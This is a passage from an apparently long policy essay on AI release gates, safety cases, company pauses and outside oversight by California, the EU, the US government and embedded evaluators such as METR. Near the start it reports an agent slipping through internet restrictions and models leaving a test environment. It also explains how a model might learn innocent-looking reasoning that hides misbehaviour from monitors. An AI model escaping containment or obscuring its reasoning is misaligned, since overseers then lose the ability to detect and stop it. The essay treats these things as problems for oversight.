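At about the same time, OpenAI proposed a gate much earlier in development. According to thezvi's summary of the proposal, OpenAI aims to write a safety case before it starts a frontier training run. The company had just paused training of its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

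The technical part would cover how developers check the training tasks and scoring, measure alignment, and contain and monitor the model. It would also rule out training on the model's *chain of thought*, its written reasoning. If developers penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway, and they would lose a useful warning.

The operational part resembles a release gate. Staff would record dissent in *pre-mortems*, exercises in which they imagine the run has gone badly and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run. OpenAI would also need a way to pause the run or return to an earlier version, a list of residual risks, and rules for escalating and investigating incidents.

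A safety case of this kind would have required someone to write down why they believed the models in the Hugging Face incident could not leave their test environment. It might not have prevented the breach, because engineers can believe an environment is sealed when it has a flaw they don't know about. Monitoring and the ability to stop a run quickly therefore matter too, and the safety case should include a test of how long staff take to notice an escape and shut the model down.

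thezvi would like more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff, because the three approvers all sit at a similar level of management. He also wants an attempt by a model to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That is a good rule, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard. He thinks the full list would be a large improvement, but still not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

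OpenAI calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework for them. Until OpenAI finishes the framework, a team with an incomplete case could presumably still start a run.

### Anthropic drops a pledge, then pauses

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it loosened that promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). It said this was because the policy environment now favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic also promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions.

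The change removed the promise to pause when rivals are close, which is when such a pledge is mainly useful, because a company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing. However, if one careful company stops and three less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it had never needed a policy to allow that.

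Anthropic had changed its own rules before. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed, poor-quality tests. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

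Each change may have been reasonable, since three days made little difference and few companies can defend against a skilled insider working for a foreign state. Outsiders know about the changes because Anthropic published them. But a company that can lower a pass mark just before a launch does not have a very strong gate, even if it does so openly. One remedy would be to apply any relaxation only to models whose training starts after the company announces it.

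On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which had paused the general release of new frontier models, announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next one from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). Existing products stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

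Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights and the alignment of its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. UNN reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. These steps are stronger evidence of a real pause than the delay alone, because a company could delay a release for commercial reasons without reassigning its engineers.

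Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. The wait gives staff time to find faults in the model before its successors can inherit them, and it slows *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

Fourteen days is shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei himself suggests. If major models come out about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, a 14-day wait covers about 13% of the gap between releases, while 60 to 90 days would cover about 55% to 82%. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. At its current length, the wait is more useful for a short inspection than for slowing development, though Anthropic may lengthen it later.

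### Do self-set gates hold under competition?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the companies' earlier pauses but told Fortune (2026) in September that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism also applies to the November pause, which Anthropic said it would extend if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is satisfied, but they could check its progress against a published list of conditions for restarting.

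Other critics doubt Anthropic's whole approach. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On this view, a careful developer at the frontier still makes things worse because its rivals speed up to keep pace, and a six-week delay does little to change that.

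In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends leading the field by arguing that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading also accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead.

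OpenAI's 2025 framework offers some support for this from outside Anthropic. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and it credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which risks to track. Developers do borrow one another's safety practices, and they might borrow weaker rules in the same way. OpenAI published its clause on rivals ten months before Anthropic loosened its pledge, although nothing shows that one led to the other.

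Investors did not react badly to the November pause either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since many things move a share price, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

Defenders of self-set gates include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former adviser to the Trump administration, who thinks AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News. Others who oppose a slowdown warn that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. Developers know their own models best and can change a test faster than a legislature can, but knowing about a fault does not give a company a reason to act on it when delay is expensive.

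The decisions of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model or a training run without a law forcing them to, which is evidence against a completely cynical view. But both could keep selling their existing models, and the delays they announced were weeks rather than years. In September, thezvi urged Anthropic to hold back its next top model for the rest of the year. He argued that Anthropic could wait because it was ahead and OpenAI was being cautious. He would have dropped the request if OpenAI launched a major upgrade or another company caught up.

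A company would face a harder test if withholding a finished model for six months meant losing customers to a rival. Anthropic's pause on general releases could become that test if it lasts. Amodei does not want to depend on companies passing it, and most of his November essay argues for legislation.

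## Who can check a developer's gate from outside?

When OpenAI or Anthropic judges a model safe enough to release, people outside the company mostly have to trust its judgment. By late 2026, state officials, the European Commission, US federal agencies and private evaluators could each check some part of such a decision. The value of a check depends on what the checker may see, whether the developer chose the checker, whether the checker can stop a release, and what happens if the checker finds a problem.

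| Outside check | What the checker may see | Who chooses the checker | Can it stop a release? | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The law | No | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if the developer broke the law |
| California's 2026 auditor laws | Whatever the audit covers | The developer | No | A report that may count in court |
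| EU AI Act | Documents and, if necessary, the model | The law | Yes, once the model is on the market | Orders and fines |
| US early access | The model, for up to 30 days | The government | Not formally | A request to limit the release |
| White House accord | The developer's controls | The developer | No | A report to a board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk staff see | The developer | No such power announced | METR can publish it |

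### State laws on disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the main duties. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they must also publish a transparency report before deploying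 a model, which must describe the role of any outside evaluators.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore publish a weak release gate and still comply. But the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. If a company published a limit, released a model that exceeded it and claimed to have followed its rules, it could be breaking the law.

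ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. SB 53 covers a developer's records, but it covers a release gate only to the extent that the developer has described one. It does not require a named owner for each control.

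*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the best overview of the first year of California's SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies ways to verify their claims, an approach that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step, but some basic choices are still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also says California needs more capable evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

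The legal definition of an incident may be part of the problem. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, so it may not cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which no one reported an injury. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on extending incident reporting to loss-of-control events.

Another weakness is that companies can write one document for the state and another for themselves. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a company will file one version for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI also has two documents. A company may have a decent reason for this, because it might promise more if missing a target isn't a legal violation. But the state will probably find the stricter promises harder to enforce.

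New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its own proposals, California and New York both require developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and system cards. New York's law therefore mostly covers the same records as California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315, which will add compulsory annual audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's release decisions with its published rules, which no official in California routinely does. An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its gate, but usually too late to stop the release.

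### California's auditor laws

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it, and its author, Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that they might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). They returned in a voluntary form seven months later, while Newsom was still governor.

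California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's controls comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. Each report must cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards and what the audit could not establish. An auditor would therefore examine the company's records and, if the company has a written release gate, its release decisions.

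The second law creates a higher, voluntary credential for *independent verification organisations*. The state must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, argued that the industry should not grade its own homework. It still can, because neither law requires a developer to get an audit. Developers do have an incentive to get one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for an audit, so the companies that most need one may be the least likely to have it.

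In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies to check the companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and on creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

### The European Union

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

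The European Commission does not approve models before release, so it can stop a model only after it has been released. A hosted model can still be withdrawn at that point, but published weights cannot be recalled. The EU's code of practice covers more of its signatories' internal arrangements than California's law does, because it addresses who is responsible for each risk, though not for each safeguard.

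Governments also disagree about which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can therefore face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none of SB 53's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look small but have often blocked legislation.

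### Early access and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials with this access can examine a model at the release gate, but the order does not give them the company's evidence register or the names of its control owners.

TechCentral reports that OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launching GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it then limited the first release to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. Sam Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the restriction temporary and argued that it should not become the permanent standard, because it kept useful tools from developers, businesses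 and security specialists.

The order is voluntary, but OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. OpenAI was still working with officials on a "repeatable process" for future releases, so there was no settled standard for GPT-5.6 to meet. If officials don't specify what evidence is missing, the developer has to guess what would end the delay.

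Dario Amodei wanted the order to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

### The White House accord and a standards body

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

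- They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team will check that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord gets closer to ownership than most of the other arrangements because it makes a team and a committee responsible for getting faults fixed. But a team is not a named owner, and an auditor who finds a fault has no stated power to hold back a release. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have kept to the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed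 up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The accord itself allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards. Separately, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could directly influence developers' release gates if it set common pass marks, but its founders would be writing the rules for their own products.

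Competition law may limit agreements between rival developers to delay products, since these can look like a cartel. When thezvi urged Anthropic to hold back its next top model, he avoided asking for a formal commitment because of this concern. He thinks companies avoid the problem if they are responding to a law or a lawsuit, which is one practical advantage of legislation over a private agreement.

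### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test a finished model. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and can observe a model during training and ask staff how they made a decision. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and access to internal systems roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a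 redaction without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is in the highest tier, and most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than it does.

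METR can therefore examine the gate, the records and the people responsible, which is more access than SB 53 gives the state of California. METR's main power is publicity, which could matter considerably to a company that markets itself on safety, but much less to one whose customers do not care about safety.

METR's team also has a great deal to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. He would treat METR's work as a pilot. With so few people, METR would probably learn more by following a handful of release decisions from first test to final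 signature than by sampling everything.

### What Amodei wants Congress to do

Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation on 30 November. The first would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. The second would require tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The third would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth would make it a legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days, as he has proposed, before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors.

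The fifth principle affects release gates most directly. A qualified agency would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards required at each one. It could block the training or use of any model that passed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. A developer could no longer relax a threshold just before a launch, because the agency would control it.

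States could still pass stricter laws in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would also remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules. These are strong powers over gates and records, but none of the five principles covers who is responsible for each safeguard. An agency could block a model because its malware filter failed and still not know who is responsible for repairing it.

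### Objections and replies

Many critics suspect that the plan would protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that if the rules cover only companies that can afford many lawyers, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while the largest current models use about 10^27. Amodei answers that the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

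A revenue test like SB 53's would largely settle the argument about small firms, whatever the computing threshold. It would not stop the large companies from shaping the rules, because they employ so many of the people who understand the subject. One co-author of the Carnegie report is now at Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives SB 53 reports, and one adviser is at OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and do not show bias. A regulator could still require its staff and evaluators to disclose them, and apply a waiting period like the 12 months in California's auditor law.

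Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei would make the agency follow a defined administrative process before it blocked a model, which is only a partial answer until someone writes the process down. But US officials already held back models in June with no settled process, so a law could make them more accountable than they are now by requiring written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

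Auditors have a reason to be lenient with developers who pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and admits there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

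In June, Anthropic had suggested a remedy: a law requiring each developer to have at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop for the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment matters at least as much as the source of the money, because a strict evaluator could still lose work if developers paid into a common fund but picked their own evaluators.

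Developers worry that people with deep access will leak secrets, and attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its public systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. Anthropic keeps its model designs from METR's team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public-records law and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

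These precautions can hinder evaluation, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has already shrunk because companies have intellectual property to hide. When METR and a company disagree about a redaction, METR can currently only tell the public that it objects. A third party with clearance to read the passage could decide such disputes.

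Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports risk reports and audits, but expects an unwilling company to follow the letter of the rules while disclosing little. The power to block a model is the best protection against this, if the agency treats missing evidence as a failure.

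Hot Air objects that US rules would bind only US companies while Chinese developers carried on. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls on chips and use the resulting lead to move more carefully. Whether that works depends on the size of the lead, which he estimates is rarely more than six to 12 months. Waiting 60 to 90 days before each major model could use up a good part of it.

### An outside check on Alder

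In the invented example, Alder trained Alder-2 with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it only in the United States. SB 53 does not apply to it, and no federal agency has asked to see the model. The only outside check comes from the auditor whom the bank and two other customers are paying.

The auditor reads the transcripts of both audits for hidden behaviour and finds nothing that contradicts Alder's summary. The data records are also in order. But one of the 23 changes to the live system prompt since launch has only one approval. During an outage, an engineer introduced a new prompt using an emergency command meant only for restoring old ones. The prompt was harmless, but the command would have let anyone with that engineer's password change the product alone.

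The auditor cannot order Alder to do anything, but the contract requires her to send the same report to Alder and all three customers, so Alder cannot soften it first. The bank's approver does not let the payment teams use the assistant. Weiss, who owns the signature check at Alder, changes the command so that it accepts only bundles that have passed the gate. The auditor tries to get a new prompt past the check and fails. The approver then lets ten of the 80 payment programmers start using the assistant, with a second reviewer for every change.
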